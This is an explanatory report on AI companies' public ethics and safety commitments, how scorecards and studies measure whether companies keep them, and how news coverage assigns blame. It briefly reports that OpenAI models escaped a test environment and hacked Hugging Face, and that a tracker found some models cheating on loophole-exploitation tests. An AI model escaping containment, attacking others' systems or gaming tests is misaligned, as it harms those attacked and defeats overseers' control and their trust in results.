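# Public reaction to AI companies' ethics and safety commitments, and the part played by science fiction

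## What AI companies have promised, and to whom

AI companies publish commitments about how they will build, test and sell AI, and what they will refuse to do with it. A commitment here means any public statement by a company that it will or will not do something, whether or not anyone can enforce it. A voluntary commitment carries no legal penalty if the company breaks it, and until recently nearly all AI commitments were voluntary. The best-known commitments come from frontier developers, also called labs, which build the most capable general-purpose models. They include OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google and Meta.

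AI companies have made these promises to everyone from their own engineers to "humanity", and in very different legal forms. Much of the argument about whether a company kept its word depends on which form the promise took.

### Five kinds of promise

Ethics principles are the loosest kind of promise. In June 2018 Google published seven objectives for its AI work: it should benefit society, avoid unfair bias, be safe, answer to people, protect privacy, meet scientific standards, and be made available only for uses that fit the other six. Google described them as "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". But the wording leaves most decisions with the company. Google would proceed where it believed the benefits substantially exceeded the risks, and nobody outside Google had standing to dispute that belief. A company can rewrite principles like these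 whenever it likes, with some bad press as the only consequence.

Google's 2018 document also ruled out certain uses of AI. This kind of promise is easier to check, because outsiders can sometimes see whether a company took a contract. Google made it after employees revolted over Project Maven, a Pentagon project for analysing drone footage. Thousands signed a petition against the project in April and dozens resigned in May, as Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. Google then ruled out weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, but kept the right to work with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment and search and rescue. If anyone enforced this promise, it was the staff. Google could drop it without anyone's consent. Fortune reported in *Google axes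 its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) that Google deleted the vows on weapons and surveillance on 4 February 2025. The privacy group EPIC accused Google of breaking its word in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025).

Pledges to governments seem more serious. In July 2023, seven companies made eight commitments to the White House. They promised to let testers attack their models before release (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), reward outsiders who find flaws, mark AI-generated content, report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and use AI to address society's largest problems. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024.

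*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the government attached no penalty to the commitments and set up no monitoring. The July text covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company that trailed the leaders could sign it without taking on any obligations for the models it was building. The September version compared models with the company's own best model instead. The Trump administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI but not these commitments. Signatories vary widely in how well they have kept them.

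In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies went further on paper. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) reports that each agreed to publish a safety framework setting out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In the extreme case, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies would set the thresholds themselves, with advice from governments "as appropriate". Six months earlier, at the Bletchley summit in Britain, four developers had agreed to open their models to testing before release, but Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cited a Politico report that three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access.

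Safety frameworks began as voluntary promises but are now partly required by law. OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework in 2023 and could at first amend it as freely as Google could edit its principles. California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin described it as the first law of its kind in the United States in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It applies in full to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a framework, comply with it, and make no materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, according to the text in *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws.

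A developer may still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. That maximum is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company subject to the full duties, so I don't expect the fine itself to be the main reason companies comply.

Charters and ownership structures tie a promise to the question of who controls the company. OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, when The Next Web reported on it in *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018). In it OpenAI declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and made an unusual offer. If another project that shared its values and its concern for safety came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and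 start assisting" that project. (OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.)

In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published five new principles in *Our principles* (2026). The document does not include that offer or mention the Charter, which was still on the company's website in June. Altman did promise to be open about when, how and why the principles change. The Decoder's article *Sam Altman outlines five principles* interpreted the last principle, "adaptability", as explicitly reserving the right to change course.

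OpenAI's ownership structure is harder to change. OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, and Delaware law makes the state's elected attorney general the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". The attorney general, Kathy Jennings, attached conditions when OpenAI reorganised its business as a for-profit public benefit corporation in October 2025. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) lists them. The nonprofit appoints and removes the corporation's directors. On safety questions, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

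California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed a parallel agreement, the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). OpenAI's nonprofit must give him 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or mission. Disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court, and the agreement can end only with both parties' written consent.

These commitments have weaknesses. The nonprofit's control rests on a special class of shares, which its board may decide to give up. California's agreement requires the corporation to publish the Charter but not to obey it, although Jennings's conditions do call for the corporation to use the Charter's principles. Robert Weissman, a critic quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Gioino (2026) reports in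 *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the company dropped the word "safely" from the statement.

In November 2026 Bonta tried another route and sued OpenAI for having "misled and endangered the public", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The previous July, OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. The suit relies on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Both are much older than any AI statute. Bonta argues that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive, and he wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices at issue, as the Associated Press reported in Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered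 Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major lab has identified.

These are allegations, but if the argument succeeds, it could create an awkward incentive for companies to delete their promises, as Google did, because they might be penalized only if they go on advertising safeguards they do not apply.

### From 2018 to autumn 2026

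- April 2018: OpenAI publishes its Charter.
- June 2018: Google publishes its AI principles and its list of refused uses.
- July 2023: Seven companies make eight commitments to the White House.
- November 2023: Four developers agree at Bletchley to testing before release.
- May 2024: Sixteen companies sign the Seoul commitments.
- February 2025: Google deletes its vows on weapons and surveillance.
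- September 2025: California's governor signs SB 53.
- October 2025: Delaware and California accept OpenAI's restructuring, on conditions.
- January 2026: SB 53 takes effect.
- February 2026: Anthropic rewrites its safety framework and drops a pledge to pause.
- April 2026: OpenAI publishes five new principles.
- July 2026: OpenAI models hack into Hugging Face during a test.
- September 2026: Six technology companies sign a voluntary accord at the White House.
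- October 2026: Bonta announces a subpoena, in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).
- November 2026: California sues OpenAI.

### "Ethics" and "safety"

In 2018 Google listed safety as one of seven ethical objectives. Since then, "safety" and "ethics" have come to refer to different concerns. Frontier developers mostly use "safety" to mean keeping a model from doing serious damage, for instance by helping someone make a weapon, attacking computer systems or escaping human control. Critics who talk about "ethics" more often mean fairness, rights, working conditions and the distribution of power.

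*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) counted references to ethics and safety in 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 articles, or 3.8%, contained any form of the word "ethics", and 11 of those used it once. The articles from 2024 contained 687 mentions of "safe" or "safety" and seven of "ethics". The article that used "ethics" most announced the hiring of a compliance officer, and the word appeared there because it had been part of his job title at Uber. The word was more common in OpenAI's research publications, appearing in 31 of the 180 that the researchers reviewed.

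Word counts are an imperfect measure because OpenAI can write about bias or privacy without using the word "ethics", and the raw yearly totals partly reflect how much it published. Still, a gap of roughly a hundred to one is hard to attribute to chance. Wilfley and colleagues relate the gap to critics' charge that the whole industry engages in ethics washing, which means using the language of ethics to improve a company's reputation without limiting its conduct. They also argue that OpenAI's executives drew attention away from more immediate problems, such as lost jobs, by talking about catastrophe. A less suspicious explanation for part of the gap is that a company can test whether a model gives useful help with a pathogen but has no comparable test for justice.

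"Safety" also has more than one meaning. SB 53 covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. At least eight states are suing OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms children and gives dangerous medical advice. Most people would call these safety problems too, but the statute's definition excludes harm that reaches users one at a time, so a company can fully follow its safety framework and still look unsafe to a parent.

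### Frames, trust and trustworthiness

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that selects what the problem is, who caused it and who should act. Suppose a cyclist falls on a wet road. Two neighbours may agree on every fact but frame the fall differently, one saying that he was riding too fast and the other that the council never repaired the drain.

When Bonta announced the lawsuit, he acknowledged that the Hugging Face attack had called up "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok", then blamed a company culture that puts growth ahead of safety. His account makes OpenAI answerable for the attack, whereas blaming the machine would make it hard to say who is. OpenAI replied by describing the problem as a technical difficulty that the whole industry shares.

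People trust a company when they believe it will act well, and the company is trustworthy if it does. A customer may trust a garage because the receptionist is friendly, even though nobody has checked her brakes. She may also avoid a garage that does honest work because a different mechanic once cheated her brother. A survey can measure how much she trusts a garage, but someone has to inspect the brakes to find out whether the garage does good work. A rise in public trust is therefore good news only if the company has earned it, and a fall may mean that people have become better informed.

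### Which public?

At least five groups react to these promises, and they differ in how they get heard, what they know and what they stand to lose.

Survey respondents come closest to representing the whole population, if the pollster has drawn the sample well. However, many will never have read a safety framework and give an opinion because somebody asked. People who volunteer opinions online tend to know more and feel more strongly, and a few prolific writers can fill a forum, so an angry thread is poor evidence that most adults are angry.

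Some paying users may distrust the company but still renew because the tool is useful, so subscription figures are a bad measure of trust. Journalists react as part of their job and need an event to report, such as a launch, a leak or a lawsuit. A company that quietly keeps a promise seldom provides one. What journalists choose to cover also shapes what the other groups hear about.

A company's own staff can see whether it does what it has announced, and SB 53 gives legal protection to those who report dangers. But they also depend on the company for their income, so their silence is hard to interpret. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a petition, but only dozens were willing to give up their jobs. The protesters were few compared with the users of Google's products, yet within about two months the company had stated in writing what it would refuse to do.

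## How companies describe their duties, and how far the record matches

The wording of a promise determines what a company can later be blamed for. For example, a developer that wants to reassure people about biological weapons could promise not to release a model until an outside laboratory has confirmed that the safeguards work, or it could promise to take appropriate steps to develop safeguards. If it then releases the model without an outside test, it has broken the first promise, but under the second it can say that it is still taking those steps.

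Safety frameworks contain much of the vaguer language. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so unattainable criteria don't fully explain the low scores.

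Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development, and they left it unclear who would decide. They used words like "severe" to describe the risks they would not accept but gave no way to measure severity. Several judged risk by comparison with their competitors, so they could lower their standards after a rival did and still be following their own frameworks.

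Some vagueness is reasonable, because nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do in two years, and a precise safeguard named today may no longer work by then. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be practical for this reason. They also scored only what companies had written, so a developer that works carefully but writes little down would score badly. But outsiders can't see how carefully a company works, and if its document leaves every important decision open, they will struggle to show later that the company broke it.

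The wording of pledges has already caused disputes. In the White House pledges of 2023, companies promised to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about risks. Meta claimed to have kept this pledge by publishing material about what its models could and could not do. Wang and colleagues, who scored the signatories' performance, gave Meta no credit for that material because they read the pledge as requiring companies to share more than they make public. The wording supports either reading.

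### The words companies choose

To measure how often OpenAI wrote about "ethics" and "safety", Wilfley and colleagues reduced words to their base forms, so that "safe", "safely" and "safety" counted together. They then sorted related terms into 75 concepts and counted each concept by year. They also used software to group phrases with similar meanings. Finally, they read the articles and papers that mentioned ethics to see how the word was used.

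These are the website counts for three of the concepts since 2019:

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Safety | 121 | 27 | 24 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| Risk | 19 | 9 | 12 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |

Over the whole period, the table lists 1,688 uses of "safety", 886 of "risk" and 16 of "ethics". The count for "ethics" is slightly too low because some articles used the word two or three times, but the true total is at most 26.

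The research papers may use "ethics" more often partly because they are longer. Of the 30 papers the researchers examined closely, 24 used the word three times or fewer. Two of the three papers that used it most had co-authors from outside OpenAI, and Wilfley and colleagues suggest that working with academics encourages a company to discuss ethics openly.

They published a heat map instead of a table for "safety" and "risk" in the papers, and they describe both words as consistently present, with peaks in 2019 and 2023. The contrast between the website and the papers is therefore measured well for "ethics" but only roughly for "safety" and "risk".

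Counts like these can show that a company's vocabulary changed, and when, but they are much weaker evidence of why. "Policy" appeared 143 times on OpenAI's website in 2017, 11 times in 2021 and 122 times in 2024. The early uses were mostly technical, so the drop does not establish that OpenAI lost interest in politics. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and reward, a "policy" is the rule by which the system chooses its next action. Similarly, the jump in "safety" to 121 uses in 2019 is probably due in part to Safety Gym, a set of test environments that OpenAI released that year.

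To show that OpenAI deliberately avoided the word "ethics", a researcher would need drafts, internal messages or testimony from the people who chose the wording. A comparison with other companies would also help, because it would show whether OpenAI's wording was unusual in the industry. Wilfley and colleagues, who studied only OpenAI, call for that comparison. OpenAI's own labels are a little more suggestive. It had filed 52 research articles under "Ethics & Safety", but only seven of them used "ethics" in the text.

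In *Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared the websites of four companies (OpenAI, Google, Grok's maker xAI, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek) with the companies' technical reports and their chatbots' answers to questions about responsible AI. None of the four companies named on its website the person or body that would answer for irresponsible behaviour. This is a serious gap, because people need to know where to take a complaint.

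The technical reports rarely used the vocabulary of responsible AI. xAI had not published one in time for the study, but in the other three companies' reports the researchers found 391 uses of their keywords in about 97,900 words, or 0.4% (misprinted as .004%). Nearly half were "safe" or "safety", while "human rights" and "public interest" never appeared. The researchers counted generously in places, including "account" under accountability and "responsiveness" under responsibility. It is also hard to say what percentage would have been adequate, since engineers write technical reports mainly to explain how they built a model and how well it performs.

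Aaronson and Moreno got far more detail from the chatbots when they asked each one how its maker had trained it to respect users' rights, promote democratic values, be fair, include everyone and learn from feedback. According to DeepSeek's chatbot, it was designed to respect freedom of expression and pluralism, but DeepSeek's technical report did not mention democracy and mentioned safety only once, in a chart. On users' rights, all four chatbots' answers covered privacy but left out other rights, such as free expression. The researchers contrast those assurances with press reports that private conversations with Grok and ChatGPT had appeared in search engine results.

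Aaronson and Moreno acknowledge that chatbots only predict likely words, but they think the answers still reflect what companies prioritised in training. This inference is weak because a chatbot can convincingly describe a training process that never took place, and the sentence about pluralism could have appeared without anyone at DeepSeek approving it. The answers are better evidence of what users are likely to read. Someone who asks ChatGPT whether OpenAI respects her rights may get an assurance that OpenAI has never given in its own documents.

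### What sixteen companies could show for their pledges

Wang and colleagues checked whether companies had published evidence of keeping their promises to the White House. They divided the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators, with two to seven per pledge, and tied each indicator to a passage in the pledges. For the pledge on risks to society, for example, they checked whether the company empowers its trust and safety team, does AI safety research, advances privacy and protects children.

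Two researchers separately scored 16 companies on 30 indicators and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about three-quarters. The whole team discussed the rest. They accepted only material that the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks and news reports. A company got a point for each indicator that this material showed it had met.

The companies averaged 53.3%, or 256 of 480 points in total. OpenAI scored highest with 25 of 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 24. Apple scored lowest with four, but it had signed only in July 2024 and had less than six months to publish anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 44.6%.

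Companies got some of these points without any extra effort. The average for the pledge on marking AI-generated content was 92%, largely because companies that made no audio or image models received full marks by default. Without the default points, the overall average would be about 50%. All 16 companies got the point for reporting their models' capabilities, which they would presumably have done anyway to attract customers. No company got the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

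The pledge to protect model weights had the lowest score. Anyone who steals the weights has the model and can try to strip out its safeguards. The researchers turned this pledge into three indicators and gave points as follows:

- **Secure storage of the weights:** five companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir).
- **A programme to detect threats from insiders:** two companies (Anthropic and Palantir).
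- **Access only for staff who need it:** four companies (Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir).

Three indicators for 16 companies make 48 possible points. The companies earned 11, which is 22.9%.

Palantir's perfect score is misleading, however. The researchers gave the data-analysis software company all three points by default because, as far as they knew, it did not develop frontier models. Their abstract gives an average of 17% for this pledge, which matches counting Palantir's three points as zeros. Leaving Palantir out gives eight points out of 45, or about 18%, and the pledge still ranks last.

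A zero means that the researchers found too little public evidence to award the point, so a low score does not show that a company broke its promise. The company may simply have said nothing. Anthropic got no point for restricting access to model weights because its published policy discussed access controls without stating specifically that they covered the weights. OpenAI missed the point for empowering its trust and safety team partly because it had written about a "Safety and Security Committee" rather than a team of that name.

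Companies also have a good reason to say little about security, since a detailed description of their defences could help a thief. Wang and colleagues concede this but note that, for each of the three indicators, at least one company had disclosed something relevant, so others could probably say more. Only the pledge on public reporting obliged companies to publish, so a company could have kept the other seven pledges in full and still scored nothing on them.

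A point can also make a company's record look better than it is. Meta received credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers chose to reward helpful steps even when a company was also doing something that worked against them.

In December 2026 Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report on how well companies protect their weights. According to that report, security assessments had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3 on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. Defences at that level may stop criminals but could fail against highly skilled hackers working for a government. Anthropic had acknowledged such a weakness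 in August and maintained that no leading developer had reached the required level. Yet OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had the best scores of any model developer on the weights pledge. They had published evidence for two of its three parts, but that doesn't establish that their defences are strong enough.

### Scorecards from 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most recent scorecard of individual companies' overall safety practice. It was published in July and uses evidence up to 3 June. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk testing to whistleblower protection. The reviewers chose their own weights and used the American grade scale, on which an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

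The table sets the results beside those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the edition published the previous December.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
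| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 (F) |

OpenAI's grade fell because its score dropped by 0.03, which is too little to be meaningful. The falls at xAI and DeepSeek are harder to dismiss, although the editions are not perfectly comparable because the institute had added two indicators since December, on harmful incidents and military use.

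The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Some had made pausing depend on what competitors did, the kind of clause Stelling and colleagues had warned about. The Future of Life Institute also compared reassuring statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI with the companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. It concluded that stated commitments were "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

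OpenAI's C and its 83% on the White House pledges measure different things. Wang and colleagues checked whether OpenAI could point to something that matched each phrase of a fairly modest text, while the institute's reviewers judged whether the company's practices were good enough for the dangers they foresee. A reviewer who thought those dangers remote would probably have given a higher grade. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns.

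The index may also reward companies for cooperating with it. Five of the nine answered the institute's survey, and those five took the top five places. Their answers gave reviewers information they lacked about the other four, and taking part in the survey is itself one of the 37 indicators. The ranking could also reflect safer companies being more open. Mistral, a French company that did not respond and came last, told Axios that the approach penalises developers that release their weights for others to inspect and adapt.

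*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index from November, gives separate credit for signing a safety commitment and for reporting progress on it, but its criteria refer to a jurisdiction's "domestic actors", not to particular firms. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, found that more organisations were adopting responsible-AI policies but that these efforts lagged behind the spread of AI.

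A tracker that the safety startup Gray Swan launched in December tests the models instead of the documents. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, one of Google DeepMind's models cheated on 62.8% of the tests for exploiting loopholes, and the best OpenAI model on 0.8%. The two companies are next to each other in the institute's index, so someone who read only the index would not expect such a large gap.

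### Ethics washing, and the best reply to the charge

Critics who accuse companies of ethics washing think that product schedules, partnerships and revenue determine what a company does, regardless of its published principles. Those principles may even do harm if they lead legislators to believe that the company is already regulating itself.

Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI's public language shows "significant ethics washing", although the company hardly ever used the word "ethics". They use the term broadly, drawing on earlier scholarship which argues that companies prefer words such as "safety", "trust" and "responsibility" because talk of justice would raise more awkward questions about power.

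The broader charge is more plausible but harder to prove. "Safety" sometimes describes real and expensive work, such as paying outsiders to attack a model before its release. Critics can't tell that work from publicity by the wording alone, so they have to look at what a company did when keeping a promise would have hurt it. The pledges to pause are the best test so far. The four companies accepted a limit on their conduct, then loosened it while their models were becoming more capable.

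The companies already had rivals when they made the pledges, so if they always intended to stop only when their competitors did, they should have said so then. A defender would say that a company which stops alone may only hand the lead to a less careful rival. That argument may well be sincere, and it may even be right, but the companies could have made it at the time of the pledges.

The best reply to the charge is that other people can use a company's public promise whether or not the company was sincere. An engineer who objects to a rushed release can quote the company's own framework to her manager, which is easier than relying on her conscience alone. In 2025, journalists could compare Google's old text with the new and report that the company had abandoned its promises on weapons. Stelling and colleagues similarly argue that if a company has stated explicitly how much risk it will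 accept, outsiders can see when it starts accepting more.

Courts may also use companies' public promises, whether under SB 53 or in cases like California's lawsuit against OpenAI. If OpenAI had promised nothing, California could still have sued over the Hugging Face attack, but it would have had less basis for alleging deception.

There is less evidence that this scrutiny improves what companies do. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, reported that five leading companies had answered the Future of Life Institute's survey for the first time and called this a win for transparency. Max Tegmark told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies, but as the institute's chair he is not a neutral source.

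Evidence from an older index is more independent. Since 2015 the organisation Ranking Digital Rights has scored technology and telecommunications companies on their respect for users' rights. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kogen, who reviewed the organisation's internal documents and interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. She found that the scores gave campaigners clear and newsworthy material. This supports the claim that outsiders can use such information, but does not show how often companies change their behaviour as a result.

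The reply is also weaker when the promise is vague. If a company says only that it "may consider" an action, a journalist has little to hold it to, and a prosecutor has even less. SB 53 could encourage vague wording, because the largest developers can't delete their frameworks but can still write them cautiously. A developer that promises to stop at a measurable threshold takes a legal risk that a vaguer competitor avoids. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

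Wang and colleagues recommend that pledges state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also suggest that companies report what they have done, for instance six months after signing. They praise Anthropic for a web page that lists its voluntary commitments beside the actions it has taken on each, but they caution that an entry on the page doesn't prove Anthropic has met their standard. The page does give outsiders a list to check, and they can notice if Anthropic removes an entry.

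## How news coverage assigns responsibility

Most people hear about a company's promise when a journalist reports that something has gone wrong. The report usually gives them an impression of who was at fault, even if the journalist never raised the question.

Journalists influence whom readers hold responsible by choosing whom to quote, which harm to write about, who or what to make the subject of a sentence, and who they suggest should act. Suppose a supermarket sells spoiled chicken and twelve customers fall ill. Reporters could cover this in different ways without writing anything false. A reporter who calls the supermarket's press office first will probably write about a faulty fridge, while one who starts with the customers may ask why nobody checked it. The headline "Chicken poisons twelve" leaves out the supermarket. If the article ends with advice to smell meat before cooking it,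 some readers will conclude that the customers should have been more careful.

Researchers use content analysis to find out how often journalists make each choice. They sort many articles into categories by fixed rules and count the articles in each.

### Whom journalists quote

In 2018, British news about AI came largely from the people selling it. Brennen and Nielsen, in *An Industry-Led Debate*, examined eight months of reporting in six mainstream outlets and found that most articles started from an industry concern. The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* gives the figures. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new products, announcements and initiatives. A third relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior staff, which was six times as many as relied on government and nearly twice as many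 as relied on academics. Elon Musk appeared in 12% of the articles. (The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes the 33% as a share of individual sources instead of articles, but companies come first on either reading.)

Executives launching a product want to talk about what it can do, and have little reason to mention what the company will owe people if it fails. Journalists in the British sample rarely asked whether AI was the best solution to the problem. Brennen attributed some of this to cuts in specialist science and technology reporting. A general reporter with an afternoon to write a story will struggle to challenge a company's account of its software.

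Those figures date from well before ChatGPT. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared the six months before ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 with the six months after. The study covered 5,846 articles that mentioned AI, from 18 of the most visited free news sites in the United States, Britain and India. Software then identified the kinds of situation described in the 49,120 sentences about AI. "Artists warn against AI-generated images", for example, describes a warning, with artists as the speakers. Linguists call these situations semantic frames. They are much smaller than news frames, since a single sentence can contain several.

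The average number of articles per month rose from 132 to 842. Semantic frames for making a statement grew from 2.5% to 3.5% of the total, and those for leadership from 0.6% to 1.1%. Ryazanov and colleagues think that ChatGPT, as a commercial product, worsened the industry's dominance of the debate. The frame counts are not enough to establish this, because the leadership frame also covers presidents and lawmakers, and the researchers did not check who made the statements.

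Even when journalists look beyond the companies, they often turn to the same few people. Ryazanov and colleagues cite Brennen and others, who studied 30 years of American and British coverage and found that the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space. They also cite Nguyen and Hekman, who found that one reporter, Cade Metz, had written more than 200 of 3,098 articles across four outlets. If a handful of experts and reporters share a view of who is to blame, many readers will rarely see a different view.

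### Which harms they write about

The type of harm a news story covers narrows the range of people and institutions readers are likely to blame. In a story about fraud with a cloned voice, the obvious culprit is the fraudster. Readers of a story about lost jobs may blame employers, or a government that failed to prepare. If a chatbot gives someone dangerous medical advice, it is much harder to ignore the company that made it.

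Danger became a more common theme after ChatGPT's launch. Ryazanov and colleagues listed semantic frames connected with danger, such as warnings, risks, weapons and theft. The share of articles with at least one of these frames rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Part of that rise may be because the average article mentioned AI more often, 11.8 times instead of 8.8, which gave the software more sentences to search. But danger-related frames also grew as a share of all frames, from 1.76% to 2.19%, which longer discussions of AI can't explain.

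Two annotators then read 200 danger-related sentences from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other's figures were 31% and 67.5%. Much of the increase came from sentences about specific abuses such as fraud. Sentences about vague or unspecified threats from AI also roughly doubled, to 28% by one count and 30.5% by the other. These vague sentences are particularly unhelpful for assigning responsibility, because a reader who learns only that "AI" is dangerous can't tell whether to blame a developer, a user or a regulator.

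The launch of ChatGPT was not the only possible cause. In March 2023, within the second period, the Future of Life Institute called in an open letter for a six-month pause in developing large language models, and reports about it would have added to the count of warnings. Ryazanov and colleagues don't claim to have shown causation. They also left out paywalled newspapers, including the New York Times, which supplied much of the data for earlier studies.

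*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) looks more closely at which harms appear in the news. The researchers collected articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to summarise the harms in each article and sort them into seven categories. All 12,385 articles in the final sample reported at least one harm, so the percentages below are shares of articles about harm, not of all AI news. On a test set of 300 harms, the model's labels matched the researchers' well, with a score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect.

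Misuse by malicious actors, including disinformation and cyberattacks, appeared in 31.1% of articles in the United States, the lowest share, and 38.6% in Australia, the highest. Social, economic and environmental harms ranged from 25.1% in Israel to 44.6% in South Africa. Failures and limitations of AI systems appeared in at most 21.4% of articles in any country. A company can seem less responsible for misuse than for a failure of its own system. However, the categories don't record whom journalists blamed, and a good journalist covering a scam may well ask why the software had no safeguard against it.

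News outlets' political leanings affect which harms they cover as well as whom they blame. Allaham and colleagues sorted 7,893 American articles by the political leaning of the outlet, using ratings from the website Media Bias Fact Check. Right-leaning outlets covered social, economic and environmental harms in 25.7% of their articles, compared with 36.7% for left-leaning outlets. Right-leaning outlets more often covered misuse (43.1% against 36.2%) and, perhaps surprisingly, discrimination and toxic content (36.1% against 24.9%).

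Right-wing and left-wing outlets described different victims. Outlets on the right wrote about bias against conservatives and about images from Google's Gemini that showed America's founding fathers as people of colour. Outlets on the left wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour, and about a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error. The developer is the natural target of blame in the Gemini story, but in the mortgage and arrest stories a reader might just as easily blame the lender or the police. The samples behind these comparisons are uneven, since only about 460 of the articles came from right-wing outlets.

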